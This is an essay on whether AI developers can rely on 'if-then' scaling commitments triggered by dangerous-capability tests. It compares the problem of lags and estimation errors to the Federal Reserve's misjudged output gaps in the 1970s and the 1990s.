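# Can AI developers safely scale until warning signs appear?

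## What a conditional scaling commitment is, and what it has in common with central banking

A conditional scaling commitment is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's promise to keep building more capable models unless a stated condition holds, and then to add safeguards or stop. Many people in the field call this an "if-then commitment". The condition is usually that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year.

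Central banks have worked under a similar arrangement for much longer. A central bank lets the economy expand and unemployment fall, and raises interest rates when the expansion is about to push up inflation. Nobody can observe that point directly, so the bank has to estimate it from figures that arrive late and that statisticians later revise. A wrong estimate can go uncorrected for years, as it did in the United States during the inflation of the 1970s. Monetary policy has a record of many decades, compared with about three years for the AI policies. Economists can often check what officials believed at the time against what better data later showed, which makes that record useful for studying the harm from waiting for a warning sign that is late or wrong.

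### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the AI-testing nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, worked through one such promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger in his example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical and biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. But anyone with access to such a model would in effect have an expert adviser.

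The promise begins with a level of dangerous ability that triggers the promised response. Karnofsky calls this level a tripwire, and most companies call it a capability threshold. Here, a model reaches it when it could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he suggests that "substantial" might mean a chance above 10 per cent.

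Someone then has to find out whether a given model is at that level. An experiment that would settle this would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a second group the same equipment without the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run it, because success would mean a real weapon. Developers can approximate it with safe laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties, but such trials are expensive and slow. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions on chemistry and biology, and most testing in 2024 took this form.

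If the model is at the threshold, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It may keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can run) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor store it. A company cannot train a model without storing it, so Karnofsky accepts that development would probably have to pause once there were warning signs, that is, test results or other observations suggesting that the threshold is near.

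Companies have adopted the parts of this structure unevenly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' published policies and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight until the company withdrew its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that, among the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks by the summer of 2026, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*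 (2026).

### The argument for waiting, and its premise

Karnofsky would require cheap safeguards at once. A conditional commitment is meant for safeguards that are expensive or take years to prepare, and for dangers large enough to justify them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for AI capabilities with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage and proposed six candidates, ranging from advising amateurs on weapons to automating AI research.

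In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said that some companies at the frontier of AI research have fewer than thirty employees. One person had told him that meeting the proposed security standard could mean taking the whole team off research. If the dangerous ability is decades away, the company would lose that research time for no benefit. Under a conditional promise, the company pays for testing, some planning and little else until the danger is real.

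This also makes the arrangement politically attractive. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign up because they think the safeguards will soon follow, and people who think the worry is overblown can sign up because they will have to do almost nothing if they are right. Painter thinks the promises do some good even before a model nears a threshold, because managers who see that inadequate security might one day delay a product will hire more security staff. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, also credited it with prompting the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests. Painter's organisation helps companies write these policies and Anthropic was judging itself, so neither is disinterested, but the effect is plausible and I don't expect it to depend on exactly where the threshold lies.

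The short form "if X, then Y" assumes, without saying so, that the developer will learn of X early enough to do Y. Tests have to detect the ability once a model has it, and the result has to arrive before the model, or a stolen copy, can do harm. The developer then needs enough time to put safeguards in place, some of which depend on unfinished research. Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that a model that fails a test might pass it with better prompting, further training or extra tools, so testers have to put serious effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. Even then, Karnofsky wrote, it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has reached a threshold. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, in which developers respond when tests suggest that a model is fairly near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has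 crossed it.

How much notice a buffer gives depends on the tests. Easy tests are informative only while models fail them. A model that cannot answer textbook biology questions will not guide a novice through a weapons project, but a model that can answer them may or may not be able to. As models improve, developers therefore lose the reassurance of easy tests before they have clear evidence of danger. Karnofsky proposed preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having the model guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed even those, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger was real and act on it.

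Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that it was in roughly this position. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. In the commitment's most closely studied case, then, the tests did not give the clear signal it relies on. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway.

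### The central bank's problem

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must by law pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and it targets inflation of 2 per cent a year. These aims can conflict. When many people are out of work, firms can hire at the going wage, but when almost everyone who wants a job has one, firms have to offer higher pay to attract workers from other employers. They raise prices to cover the added cost, and customers, who are also earning more, keep buying. Other workers then ask for raises to keep up with prices.

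The natural rate of unemployment is the rate below which inflation tends to rise in this way. The equivalent for production is potential output, the level of output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual and potential output. It is positive when the economy is overheated and negative when workers and machines are idle. As a rule of thumb, when the output gap is one percentage point higher, the unemployment rate is about half a point lower.

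Statisticians can measure employment and output, but they can't directly measure potential output or the natural rate of unemployment. A survey can't find the natural rate because it concerns what inflation would do at other levels of unemployment. Economists infer it from how unemployment and inflation have moved together in the past, and that relationship shifts as the population ages, technologies change and workers move between industries. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* gives similar reasons for the difficulty, and adds that lasting changes are hard to tell from temporary ones. If unemployment falls to a level that used to bring inflation and prices stay stable, the natural rate may have fallen, or inflation may still be coming.

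Waiting to find out is also a problem for a central bank because its remedy works slowly. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* explains that when the policy rate rises by more than inflation does, borrowing becomes more expensive for households and businesses. They spend and invest less, so firms' sales grow more slowly and firms tend to raise prices less quickly. Each step takes time. For example, a company halfway through building a factory will generally finish it, and wage agreements run until they expire. The Federal Reserve therefore holds that it should sometimes act before inflation or employment has moved.

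The economist John Taylor showed in 1993 that a short formula came fairly close to describing what the Federal Reserve had done from 1987 to 1992:

R = r + π + 0.5 (π − π*) + 0.5 (y − yᴾ)

R is the interest rate the bank sets, and r is the inflation-adjusted neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy in the longer run. π is inflation over the past year and π* is the target. The last bracket is the output gap. Taylor set both r and π* at 2 per cent. With inflation on target and no gap, the formula gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0, an interest rate of 4 per cent.

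Suppose inflation is 2 per cent and the central bank believes output is 4 per cent below potential when it is actually at potential. The last term becomes 0.5 × (−4), or −2, so the formula gives an interest rate of 2 per cent, which is zero after inflation, instead of the correct 4 per cent. A 4-point error in estimating the output gap, which nobody can observe, lowers the recommended rate by 2 points.

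Because the formula adds 1.5 points to the interest rate for every extra point of inflation, rising inflation will correct some of this, but slowly. As long as the bank believes the idle capacity exists, its rate stays 2 points below the correct one at every level of inflation. The rate after inflation returns to its neutral level of 2 per cent only when 0.5 (π − 2) cancels the mistaken −2, which happens when inflation reaches 6 per cent, three times the target. This illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, since real central banks revise their estimates, and the Federal Reserve consults such formulas without following them mechanically.

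The more weight the bank puts on the gap, the more damage a misjudgement does. The balanced-approach rule, another well-known formula, doubles the coefficient to 1, so the same misjudgement moves the interest rate by the full 4 points. Some economists would rather leave the gap out and adjust the rate according to inflation and output growth, which statisticians can measure. This protects the bank against a bad estimate, but the Federal Reserve notes that such rules typically make employment and inflation more variable, unless the estimates they leave out are seriously wrong.

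### Lag, error and overshoot

The natural rate and a capability threshold both mark the start of something the decision-maker is trying to prevent, so neither can be observed directly until the damage occurs. Before then, the central bank and the developer rely on indirect measurements, which can be late or wrong.

Measurement lag is the time between a change and when decision-makers can measure it. For example, a government can publish a quarter's output only after the quarter ends. In AI, the better tests are often slower. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of people doing biological work in a laboratory, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Response lag is the time between the measurement and when the response takes effect. A central bank has to wait while interest rates slowly affect prices, and a developer needs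 time to build filters or secure the model's weights.

Revision error is the difference between an estimate made when the decision was taken and a later, better-informed one. In the worked example above, it was 4 points of output. For AI models, a common source is weak elicitation, meaning tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability. In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing, included in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) found evaluations that lacked some basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models' abilities as a result. Tests can also overestimate a model's ability, for example when it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

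Overshoot is how far past a threshold things have gone when the response takes effect. It grows with the speed of change, with both lags and with any underestimate. Suppose an ability doubles every six months, testing takes three months and safeguards take another three. Even if the test is accurate and starts on the day the model reaches the threshold, the ability will be at twice the threshold level when the safeguards are in place. If the test also understates the ability by half, it won't show that the model has reached the threshold until the true level is double that, and the safeguards will arrive at four times the threshold. Both figures assume that development continues in the meantime. A developer that halts at the first reading avoids the growth during the response lag, which is why the halt matters so much to the promise.

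The usual protection against lags and errors is a safety margin, which means acting some distance below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes in the Carnegie Endowment paper, called this risk "overshooting" and set a numerical margin. The company would test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computing power that also counts better algorithms. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. A model that just missed the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level, which left some room for training to continue during the testing.

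The margin was hard to establish in practice. According to the October 2024 review, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to demonstrate the sixfold buffer, because its techniques did not allow confident predictions of how much ability a given increase in compute would bring. It relied on rough predictions and past observation, and judged the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly. The company had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This change is reasonable, but it lengthens the measurement lag to reduce revision error.

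A wider margin would cover more of both, but it makes false alarms more likely. In a false alarm, an institution makes sacrifices while the threshold is still ahead. If a central bank raises interest rates against inflation that was never coming, people lose jobs they could have kept. A developer that responds to a false alarm holds back a useful model or takes its researchers off their work, as Painter's small company feared. A conditional promise was attractive because nobody would have to make such sacrifices before the danger was real, and each addition to the safety margin gives up a little of that advantage.

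## The United States in the 1970s: policy based on an output gap that was later revised

In December 1965 the Federal Reserve was divided over whether to raise interest rates before inflation took hold. Unemployment had fallen to 4.2 per cent, and the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economic staff, counted 4 per cent unemployment as full employment. By that estimate, unemployment could fall slightly further before inflation rose, although consumer prices had been edging up for some time. William McChesney Martin, the Federal Reserve's chairman, doubted that anyone knew the right figure and wanted to raise rates early. *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* (Orphanides and Williams, 2013) describes how he won the vote by four to three and raised the rate at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks from 4 to 4.5 per cent. The three dissenters thought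 the rise premature without "more compelling evidence of inflationary dangers". One of them, Sherman Maisel, asked at a congressional hearing whether the unemployment target should now be lower, perhaps 3 per cent.

The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the natural rate of unemployment was about 6 per cent at the start of the 1970s. If it was close to that in 1965, unemployment had already fallen below it before the argument began. Inflation rose from below 2 per cent in the early 1960s to over 5 per cent by 1970.

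Officials still believed in the 4 per cent figure. In August 1970, with unemployment at 5 per cent, a senior economist told the Board of Governors that there was "virtually no risk" of a recovery adding to inflation. The committee that sets interest rates met that month, with inflation still above 4 per cent, and at one point split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor thought it unacceptable that, on the staff's forecast, output would be 5.5 to 6 per cent below potential by mid-1971. The committee then eased policy. In May 1975 its staff advised that the economy had so much slack that growth could far exceed their forecast for an extended period before excess demand became a problem.

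### Orphanides's reconstruction

In 1999, John Taylor used revised data to calculate that his formula would have called for much higher interest rates in the 1970s than the Federal Reserve set. This seemed to imply that a central bank using the formula would have avoided the inflation, but nobody had the revised data at the time. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the calculation with the figures available to officials in each quarter from the end of 1968 to the end of 1979.

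Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared real-time estimates of output, prices and potential output with the data available in October 1999, including the CBO's estimates of potential output. He took the real-time figures for output and prices from old issues of the Commerce Department's monthly *Survey of Current Business*. For potential output, he used the CEA's official estimates, which the Commerce Department printed with the resulting gap in another monthly, *Business Conditions Digest*, until the end of 1976. For the last three years he studied, he used the estimates in the annual *Economic Report of the President*.

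In 1969 the official estimate of the output gap was close to zero, but it was about 2 points too low, and the economy was already overheated. By 1975 the error was more than 10 points. *Falling Behind the Curve* (Levin and Taylor, 2013) puts the official gap at its lowest point that year at about −15 per cent, a shortfall approaching that of the Great Depression. Subtracting the error leaves a true shortfall of probably around 5 per cent, typical of an ordinary bad recession. The error shrank towards the end of the decade. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) fitted a trend to later data and found that output was back to normal by early 1972 and again in 1977, although official estimates showed spare capacity in both years.

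These errors lowered the interest rate that Taylor's formula produced by about 1 point in 1969 and by more than 5 points in 1975. In the two years before prices rose sharply in 1974, the first published figures also understated inflation by more than a point, which lowered the formula's rate by another 1.5 points. With all the real-time data, the formula tracks the Federal Reserve's policy surprisingly closely throughout the decade, so a central bank that had followed it faithfully would have made much the same mistake.

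Officials thought the natural rate of unemployment was 4 per cent when it was about 6. Economists at the time multiplied a gap in unemployment by three, not two, to get the gap in output, so this 2-point error became a 6-point error in the output gap. Under Taylor's formula, a lasting error in the gap raises inflation by an equal amount, as in the worked example earlier, so a central bank aiming for 2 per cent inflation would have settled at 8.

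Even the corrected figures are provisional. Using 1999 data, Orphanides found an error of about 2 points for 1969. Levin and Taylor later used the CBO's estimates from 2007 and put the error for the late 1960s at roughly 5 points.

### Why the error lasted

Output grew by 4.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 1969. Officials assumed that potential output would keep growing at about that pace, and in 1970 they raised their assumption from 4 to 4.3 per cent. But productivity, the amount each worker produces, had begun to grow more slowly in the late 1960s, and output grew by an average of only 2.8 per cent a year from 1970 to 1998. Officials cut the assumption to 4 per cent in 1974, 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979, but Orphanides found that they lagged behind the true slowdown throughout. If officials assume that potential output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and it actually grows by 3.3,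 the error in the estimated shortfall grows by about a percentage point every year, even if they measure actual output perfectly.

Such a slowdown is hard to see while it is happening. When output grows less than usual for a year, demand may have slumped, leaving workers and machines idle, and lower interest rates would help. Or the economy's capacity may be growing more slowly, in which case nothing is idle and lower rates will push up prices. The output figures for that year can be identical in both cases. Economists can usually tell which it was from the following years' data, because output tends to climb back towards its old path after a slump. A statistician in 1999 could estimate the trend for 1972 with 27 years of later data, but an official in 1972 had only earlier data, mostly from two decades of fast growth.

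The deep recession of 1974 and 1975 and the energy crisis made the underlying slowdown even harder to detect, because the economy was also in a real slump. Mistakes in measuring output itself also grew. Orphanides estimates that they could account for as much as 5 points of the error in 1975.

Inflation finally made officials doubt their estimates. In 1973 it rose sharply while unemployment was still well above 4 per cent, which should not have happened if 4 per cent was the danger point. The CEA lowered its estimates of potential output in January 1974, then took 4 points off its estimate for 1976 in January 1977, eleven years after the dispute between Martin and the dissenters. The inflation was the evidence the dissenters had asked for, but it was also the harm they were trying to avoid, and officials took several more years to agree on how wrong they had been.

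Asking more experts would not have helped much. Peter Clark, whose work led to the 1977 revision, reviewed research on potential output from 1964 to 1974 and found that researchers used several rival methods but disagreed very little about the answer. Every estimate was close to the CEA's or somewhat higher. The researchers had all drawn on the same two decades of experience, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. AI developers could be misled in the same way by a set of tests that all miss the same ability.

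### How large revisions usually are

The 1970s might have been an unusually difficult time to estimate the output gap. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) checks this with eight standard statistical methods for separating the trend in output from its ups and downs. The simplest fits a straight line to the logarithm of past output, and the most elaborate also use inflation. For every quarter from 1966 to 1997, the paper compares an estimate of the gap based only on data published by then with one based on the data of early 2000.

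The revisions were about as large as the gaps. A typical revision was between 1.8 and 5.1 points, depending on the method, and exceeded the typical final gap for six of the eight methods. The real-time estimate had the wrong sign in 22 per cent of quarters with the best method and 49 per cent with the worst, which is close to chance. A central bank that acts on an estimate with the wrong sign stimulates an economy that is already overheated, or slows one that has idle workers. The Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s were no better, with a typical revision of 2.8 points against a typical gap of 2.4.

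The errors were also persistent, with a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.96 from one quarter to the next. At 0.9, about two thirds of an error would remain, on average, a year later. A central bank can't wait for such errors to cancel out, as it could if each quarter's error were independent of the last.

Orphanides and van Norden reran their methods on fully revised data, using only the data up to each date. With one popular method, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth curve through the data, the typical revision had originally been 1.8 points. It was still 1.6 points in the rerun, while data revisions alone changed the estimates by only 0.7 points. The two parts can offset each other, so they don't add up to the total. Most of the error therefore came from having to estimate a trend at its latest point, and better statistics would not have removed it. The errors caused by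 bad output figures in 1975 were an exception.

Using inflation to estimate the output gap made the estimates no more reliable, even though the gap is supposed to predict inflation. The more elaborate models had more quantities to estimate, and the added error cancelled any improvement. A later paper, *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2003), found that real-time inflation forecasts that used the gap were often less accurate than forecasts that ignored it, although the same gaps had seemed quite useful in hindsight.

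The timing of the errors made them worse for policy. Around the peaks of business cycles, when overheating is most likely, all eight methods put the gap too low on average, seven by more than 1.5 points. These figures are minimums, because a revision reveals only the part of an error that later data correct.

### What the mistake cost

Inflation reached about 10 per cent in 1975, fell for a few years without going below 5 per cent, and then climbed again. In official statistics, consumer prices rose by 14.8 per cent in the year to March 1980. People also came to expect high inflation. Levin and Taylor used bond yields to estimate the inflation investors expected six years ahead, which rose from just above 1 per cent in early 1965 to about 8.5 per cent by early 1980. People who expect inflation set wages and prices to match, so a central bank then has to hold back the economy until they believe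 inflation will fall.

The Federal Reserve did tighten policy several times. It eased during the recession of 1970 and kept easing after output had returned to normal, because it still saw idle capacity. When inflation rose, it raised interest rates to about 4 points above inflation by late 1973. By then, Orphanides argues, the economy was so overextended that this could only cause a recession, although the oil crisis also contributed. The recession looked far deeper than it was, and the Fed again made policy too loose. In 1977, with output back at its trend, interest rates were about equal to inflation.

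The rate-setting committee delayed tightening once more because it feared responding to a false alarm. In March 1979 many members expected a recession within about a year, and the committee voted six to four against tightening. The economy kept growing throughout 1979, and inflation got worse.

Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979 and made bringing down inflation the priority. That October he switched to a procedure based on money growth. The federal funds rate, the overnight rate between banks that the Federal Reserve steers, was around 13 per cent that autumn and winter. It fell to about 9 per cent in a short recession in 1980, before inflation was under control, then averaged about 19 per cent in the middle of 1981. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest since the Great Depression. Even so, large investors' average forecast of inflation over the coming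 decade was slow to fall. It was about 8.75 per cent in October 1980 and did not get back to about 6.75 per cent until the spring of 1982.

Martin's half-point rate rise in 1965 was not enough to prevent what followed. It suggests how much smaller an early response can be, though nobody knows how large a rise would have been enough.

### Was the estimate really to blame?

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, object that the CEA's figures were not the only ones available. Taylor had made the stronger charge that the figures were politicised from the late 1960s and that serious analysts, including Arthur Burns, Federal Reserve chairman from 1970 to 1978, ignored them. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell found a consensus in research published by 1975 that the natural rate of unemployment was about 5.5 per cent. Economists had noticed the changing make-up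 of the labour force, although they had missed the productivity slowdown.

With the multiple of three, a natural rate 1.5 points higher makes the output shortfall 4.5 points smaller, so the 1975 gap becomes about −10 per cent instead of −15. With this estimate, and with gaps calculated from simple trends in the data of the time, Taylor's formula gives interest rates consistently higher than the actual ones. The Federal Reserve therefore had enough information to do better. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell find two other faults in its policy. It gave the gap a weight of about 0.7 to 1, compared with Taylor's 0.5, which lowers the interest rate by an extra 2 to 5 points when the gap is −10. It also kept forecasting that recessions would bring inflation down faster than they did.

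This is a good objection, and some of Orphanides's evidence supports it. In 1976 the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate about 2 points above what the official gap implied, as if it already expected the 4-point revision of the following January. But the alternative estimates were not accurate either. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell prefer a straight-line trend, the leading method of the 1970s. It had the largest revisions in Orphanides and van Norden's comparison, and when fitted to later data it shows almost no gap at the bottom of the 1975 recession. The Hodrick–Prescott filter does better for that year, with a real-time gap of about −6 per cent, but it dates from 1981. It would also have failed in early 1969, when it would have shown that output had been below trend for two years. With later data, it shows output above trend in the second of those years.

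Someone choosing among these estimates in 1975 could not have known which would turn out best. The records of 1970 and 1975 also show that policymakers and their staff argued on the assumption that the economy had a lot of slack, whatever they thought of the CEA. The objection therefore shifts some of the blame from the estimates to how strongly the Federal Reserve acted on them.

Others blame mistaken theory. In the 1960s many economists believed that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Levin and Taylor doubt that this was the main cause, because inflation surged again in the late 1970s, when most economists had given up the idea. Burns had given it up by the end of the 1960s. So had Herbert Stein, a member and later chairman of the CEA under President Nixon, whose mistake was to believe that the natural rate of unemployment was 4 per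 cent. He later called this belief "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA". A different mistaken belief is harder to rule out as a cause. For most of the 1970s Burns thought that cost pressures could keep inflation going whatever the central bank did, which would have given him less reason to raise interest rates.

Politics also played a part. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation*, a study of Federal Reserve documents from 1969 to 1981, finds at least as much support for political pressure as for any explanation based on misperception. *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (2003) finds signs of political pressure in the committee's records under Burns, along with a belief that accepting more inflation could lower unemployment. These accounts are compatible with Orphanides's, because demands for low interest rates are easier to give in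 to when the staff report plenty of idle capacity.

By Orphanides's own estimates, the error in the output gap explains a large part of average inflation in the 1970s but falls well short of explaining the peaks, so other causes may have contributed. In the 2001 paper, he estimated how the Federal Reserve had responded to its staff's forecasts. Before mid-1979, it raised the interest rate by about 0.57 points for each point on the output gap and by 1.64 points for each point of expected inflation, which is 0.64 more than the rise in inflation itself. Underestimating the gap by 1 point for a long period would therefore add 0.57 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.9 points, to inflation. The estimated gap was too low by 4.9 points on average, so the error would have added about 4.4 points and turned a target of 2 per cent into inflation of more than 6 per cent.

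To judge how much of the blame belongs to the bad estimate and how much to the decision to rely on it, Orphanides and Williams simulated the period with a model of the US economy. The central bank in the model followed a policy designed to keep both employment and inflation close to their targets. This policy kept inflation reasonably stable when it was based on the true natural rate, even with the shocks of the 1970s. When it was based on the real-time estimates, which were off by 1.2 points on average, inflation expectations drifted upwards, and the policy avoided the Great Inflation only if it put fairly little weight on employment. A simpler rule that did not need the natural rate did very well in the same conditions. The results depend on the model, but they fit the record after 1979.

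The average error in the Federal Reserve's estimates of the gap fell in those years from 4.9 to 3.6 points. If the Federal Reserve had responded to the gap as strongly as before, an error of that size would still have added about 3.2 points to inflation. But it had roughly halved its response, and Orphanides estimates that the error actually added about 1.2 points. His estimates are rough, especially for the later period, but on these figures most of the improvement came from relying less on the estimated gap. A developer who has promised to act only at a capability threshold can less easily reduce its reliance on capability measurements, because the expensive safeguards all depend on them.

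## The United States in the late 1990s and the 2010s: when the danger point was further away than estimated

In July 1996 the Federal Reserve's staff put the natural rate of unemployment between 5.5 and 6 per cent. Unemployment was about 5.5 per cent and falling, and several members of the rate-setting committee wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Martin had made the same argument in 1965, and after the 1970s it looked wise. But Alan Greenspan, the chairman, persuaded the committee to leave its rate at 5.25 per cent.

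Greenspan thought that computers were making workers more productive, so the economy could grow faster without straining its capacity. He also thought that workers who feared losing their jobs to automation were not pressing for large raises. The first official estimates did not support his view of productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that they showed annual growth in output per hour slowing from 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 per cent a year later. The revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent over the same period.

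He reached his view indirectly. Firms were paying higher wages and earning good profits without raising prices any faster, and the simplest explanation was that each hour of work was producing more than the statistics showed. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) uses the committee's transcripts to trace how he won over his colleagues nearly single-handedly. He distrusted the figures for total output and looked at individual industries instead. Over the next two years the committee raised its rate only once, by a quarter of a point in March 1997.

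The unemployment and inflation figures in the table come from *Low Interest Rates in the Late 1990s* (2016) by CEPR, a left-leaning Washington research group. The estimates of the natural rate (also called the NAIRU) come from the Federal Reserve's staff, the Council of Economic Advisers and, for 1997, *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy* (Staiger, Stock and Watson, 1997). All figures are percentages.

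| Year | Unemployment | Natural rate as estimated at the time | Consumer price inflation | Inflation without food and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.6 | about 5.7 (Council) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1996 | 5.4 | 5.5 to 6 (Fed staff) | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 1997 | 4.9 | 5.5 to 5.9 (Staiger and colleagues) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1998 | 4.5 | about 5 (Fed staff) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1999 | 4.2 | about 5 (Fed staff) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
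| 2000 | 4.0 | 5.2 in the long run, 4 to 4.5 for the time being (Council) | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Unemployment stayed below the estimated danger point for four years, and underlying inflation was lower at the end than at the start. CEPR attributes most of the rise in overall inflation in 1999 and 2000 to oil prices.

The Economic Report of the President (2000) explains how faster productivity growth could have this effect. Workers and firms settle on a normal annual raise and are slow to notice when productivity starts growing faster. Until they do, the usual raise costs the firm less per unit of output, so unemployment can fall further before firms have to raise prices. The same process had worked in reverse in the 1970s, when workers kept getting raises that were too large for the slower growth in productivity.

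Greenspan's hunch about productivity was right, but luck also contributed to the good result. The dollar was strong and import prices were falling, which lowered the natural rate by about half a point for a time, by the same report's estimate. Statisticians had also changed how they measured inflation, which made it look a little lower, according to the Economic Report of the President (1999).

If the committee had acted on the estimates and held unemployment at 6 per cent, 4.2 million more people would have been out of work by 2000, according to CEPR. I think that is closer to an upper bound, because the Federal Reserve would probably have revised its view before then. The Philadelphia Fed's *NAIRU Estimates from the Board of Governors* notes that the staff had begun to allow for faster productivity growth in its estimates by November 1997. But even if the true number were a fraction of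 CEPR's, the false alarm would have done a lot of harm.

Greenspan's waiting was also less risky than it sounds. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate by 3 percentage points in 1994 and early 1995, before inflation moved, and had reversed only a small part of the increase. As inflation fell, the unchanged rate rose in real terms, to about 3 per cent in 1997. *The Fed and the New Economy* finds that the Federal Reserve was following its usual rule throughout, once one allows for the fall in the natural rate of unemployment. On that reading, the Federal Reserve changed its estimate of the threshold and kept responding to the threshold as before.

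### A margin of error three points wide

While the committee was debating, Staiger and colleagues worked out how precisely anyone could know the natural rate. In their simplest version, they plotted each year's change in inflation against unemployment in the year before, from 1962 to 1995, and fitted a straight line:

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × unemployment

Inflation is steady when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at an unemployment rate of 2.73 ÷ 0.44, or 6.2 per cent. Their fuller versions allow for food and energy prices, the price controls of the 1970s and a natural rate that drifts over time. To get the margin of error, they tested a range of natural rates and kept every value they could not reject at the usual 5 per cent level.

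With the broadest measure of prices, the values they kept ran from 4.3 to 7.3 per cent. The narrowest range among their eight main price measures was 4.8 to 6.6 per cent. The ranges were wide because inflation barely changed in nine of the years between 1963 and 1995, although unemployment in the preceding years had been anywhere from 3.8 to 7.5 per cent.

Suppose a central bank has promised to raise interest rates when unemployment falls below the natural rate. If it waits until the data leave little doubt, it does nothing until unemployment is below 4.3 per cent, which happened in 1999. Acting as soon as it cannot rule out that the line has been crossed would mean acting at 7.3 per cent, a level unemployment fell below in 1993, six years earlier. In 1996, with unemployment at 5.4 per cent, the evidence was compatible with being more than a point above the threshold or nearly two points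 below it. The bank therefore cannot tell when to act on its promise until it decides whether acting too early or too late would be worse. Karnofsky's buffer for AI developers is a decision of this kind, in favour of acting early.

Robert Gordon, an economist who had estimated the natural rate for many years, thought this far too pessimistic. Gordon (1996), in *The Time-Varying NAIRU and its Implications for Economic Policy*, put the rate at 5.7 per cent, or 5.3 per cent with a different price index, and rejected a three-point range as inconsistent with how the economy had behaved since the late 1980s. Over the next four years, unemployment fell more than a point below both of his figures without the rise in inflation they implied, although the natural rate may itself have fallen in that time.

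Staiger and colleagues could measure how strongly unemployment affected inflation much better than they could measure the natural rate, the level of unemployment below which inflation starts to rise. They estimated that lowering unemployment from 5.5 to 4.5 per cent would add 0.9 points to inflation in the first year and 1.5 points over two years. But when they compared three imaginary forecasters who assumed natural rates of 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 per cent, they found that all three would have predicted inflation about equally well. They advised watching many indicators instead of arguing about the exact threshold. One of these, the share of factory capacity in use, predicted inflation better than unemployment did.

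### The 2010s

After the financial crisis of 2008, unemployment again fell further than officials thought it safely could. Many estimates of the natural rate, including those of Federal Reserve officials, came down by about a percentage point in the years after 2013. According to *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), Jerome Powell's speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole in his first year as chairman, a natural rate one point lower meant that about 1.6 million more people could have jobs in normal times.

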